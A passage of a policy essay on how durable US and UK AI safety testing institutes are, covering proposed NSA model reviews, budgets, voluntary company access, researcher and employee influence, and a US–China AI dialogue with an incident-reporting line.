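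Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the most important tests to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the NSA for 30 days before release, or 60 with an extension, and would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. By contrast, an order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers offer the government up to 30 days' access but rules out compulsory licensing.

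The NSA could defend its role far better than CAISSI can, because it is much larger and has powerful allies in Congress. But it is a spy agency, so it would publish little and would have no obvious interest in cooperating with China. Congressional committees can also develop their own interests. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming Democratic committee leaders have been lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over some of their work. A committee that oversaw the centre might similarly defend it to keep that work.

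### Britain's easier test

A Conservative government founded the British institute, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than bias. It survived another change of prime minister in July 2026, when Andy Burnham took over, though his government was also Labour.

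The institute's budget has grown under Labour. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing the most advanced models, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and about £66 million a year to spend. The government added £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. techUK, a British technology trade association, had asked in its budget submission for more money for the institute and considered the result a win, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

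The institute is also close to the prime minister. In September the government appointed Jade Leung as the institute's vice-chair and as a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November, at Burnham's request, the institute published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The White House was also drawing its testers closer at about the same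 time, but they were publishing less.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About £66 million, before the £120 million added in October 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own, though a bill has passed a House committee |
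| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Leadership in late 2026 | Two directors and a vice-chair | The head of NIST, as acting director |

Britain provides less evidence of durability than this record suggests, because no government has tried to weaken the institute. Labour had never promised to undo the Conservatives' AI policy, as Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order. A Labour minister said in 2024 that the government would legislate to make the institute more independent, but Parliament has passed no such law. A hostile prime minister could therefore close it without new legislation.

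### Testing by permission

Both institutes depend on companies for access to the models they test. A developer that disliked a report could give them less time with its next model, or none, and could cite its private evaluators as a substitute. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Gottheimer answers that outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government.

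The dependence can also be financial. According to techUK, Britain's new biosecurity programme, which is separate from the institute, will get £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits may cost the companies much less than their list price, but researchers who plan their work around them will find it harder to criticise the donors. This effect is hard to measure, because an institute that softened a report to keep its access would be unlikely to disclose it.

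The institutes also employ few people. The British one has a little over 100 technical staff, and the Associated Press calls its American counterpart "tiny". Closing either institute would not noticeably raise unemployment in any district, whereas DuPont could warn Congress about job losses across whole industries.

### What each institute would lose if cooperation ended

The British institute would be smaller and less prestigious if other governments lost interest in cooperation, although it would still test models for Britain's own security. Most leading developers are American, so much of its influence depends on foreign companies and governments wanting its help. It coordinates the international network and provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI risks. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked it to publish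 details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency.

CAISI has a stake in government testing but hardly any in international cooperation, and it would lose very little if that cooperation ended. The developers it works with are in the United States, its budget comes from Congress, and one of its recent tasks was to track competition with China. It might even get more money after cooperation ended if Congress became more worried about Chinese models.

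The size of this difference depends on how much testing each country does. In a hypothetical example, ten institutes share the results of 40 thorough model tests a year. The American institute runs 22 and the other nine run two each. If a small member left, it would lose access to 38 results. If the United States left, it would lose only 18, while each of the others would lose 22. The United States would therefore have the least reason to stay, even though its departure would do the most harm.

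Other members could reduce this imbalance by specialising in something the Americans need and could not quickly copy, such as tests in many languages or a confidential record of incidents from every member country. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network kept its American funding under a hostile president for a similar reason.

### Giving researchers a stake

International commitments could also create supporters among researchers, most directly through grants. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. A university group that hires people on such a grant has a reason to want the fund renewed.

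This interest would be stronger if it depended on several governments. If a country left a joint programme, its researchers could lose their eligibility for grants, their access to shared test data and their places on joint teams. Their universities would complain to the government, and universities are reasonably good lobbyists because almost every legislator has one in or near their constituency. But £15 million is a small sum to divide among universities, and computer scientists have many other sources of funding.

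Careers probably matter more in the long run. A student who spends five years learning to evaluate dangerous AI abilities has a personal stake in the field, and will later teach others and sit on grant committees. If the student entered the field because a commitment had created jobs in it, the commitment created that stake. Most of today's senior AI safety researchers were worried about the risks before governments funded their work, so their support is little evidence that commitments create defenders. The skills are also useful to AI developers, who pay far better than governments or universities.

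The International AI Safety Report gives researchers prestige rather than income. Around 100 experts wrote the first edition, published in January 2025 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel from 30 countries and several international bodies. The United States did not back the second edition in February 2026, but it still came out, with Americans among its authors. The work could continue without US endorsement because the researchers had other money and their own reasons to take part, which is also why American scientists kept contributing to the UN's climate reports after their government withdrew.

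### Researchers who can quit

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about how fast companies should develop the most capable models, by the time its organisers released it in July 2026. Amodei's essay, with nearly the same title, followed two months later. The letter may have made it easier for him and other executives to call for a slower pace by showing that many of their own staff would approve. But the attack on Hugging Face also happened in July and could alone explain their change of tone.

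Researchers can influence such decisions through expert advice, threats to leave, or votes and money. Expert advice works when someone in power wants it. Burnham had asked the institute for advice, and he announced a cabinet committee on AI and the plan for a G20 compact on the day it published its letter. A prime minister who did not want the advice could have left the letter unpublished.

Employees who threaten to quit can influence a company even when its leaders are not inclined to listen. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit after its board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. Many of them held shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed, and Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. Employees would find it harder to organise such a threat over safety, because a slowdown could lower the value of their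 shares and the company might replace those who left with people less concerned about safety.

Staff can still win concessions. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract end and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when its staff had less power over management and rivals were taking military work. Companies may keep such promises to their staff only while those staff are hard to replace.

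A single resignation can also attract attention. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned in September with a warning about the dangers of AI. The resignation may not have caused these changes, since security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were in the news at the same time.

Researchers have less power as voters or donors. If each of the 1,100 signatories gave $10,000, they would raise $11 million, less than a tenth of what the industry committee Leading the Future says it raised in 2025. Some could give far more, but their wealth is mostly in shares of the companies they want to slow down. They also have very few votes, and many live in safely Democratic parts of California. The general public could be a stronger force. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major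 factor in their choice for Congress. But these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, since voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

### The US–China dialogue

On 21 September 2026, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and American officials had discussed AI during trade consultations. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) adds that they would set up a direct line for reporting AI incidents.

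US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that he expects the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet for the third time that year.

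After the talks, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a written commitment, there is nothing specific for officials to carry out or legislators to fund.

There is no public sign that either government has given any body a permanent task or a budget under the dialogue. CAISI would be the natural American participant in an exchange on testing, and that role would give it a stake in cooperation that it now lacks. China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025, links universities and research institutes that have their own budgets and other work. If each side chose an office to hold regular technical meetings, a few dozen specialists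 might come to depend on the dialogue.

The incident line is the most promising part because it needs staff to answer it. In 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange notices such as warnings of missile tests. The American centre, in the State Department, still operates around the clock, although several of the treaties it served have ended. Its staff handle notices under many agreements, so the centre remains useful when one treaty ends.

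Without such an office, a dialogue can easily lapse. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed under Biden. China has suspended talks on other subjects, including climate in 2022 and nuclear arms control in 2024, to protest American policy on Taiwan. The link to trade negotiations could protect the new dialogue if both sides want a trade deal, but a trade dispute could end it just as easily.

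### Money and practice without a statute

The United States remains a member of the institutes' international network but no longer leads it. Neither Britain nor the United States has a statute protecting its institute or binding rules requiring developers to submit models. The American centre's budget survived the change of government but did not grow, and its leadership and public reporting have suffered badly. Developers' cooperation has held up best, since they signed more testing agreements under Trump than under Biden. Obernolte's bills will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends on 3 January.
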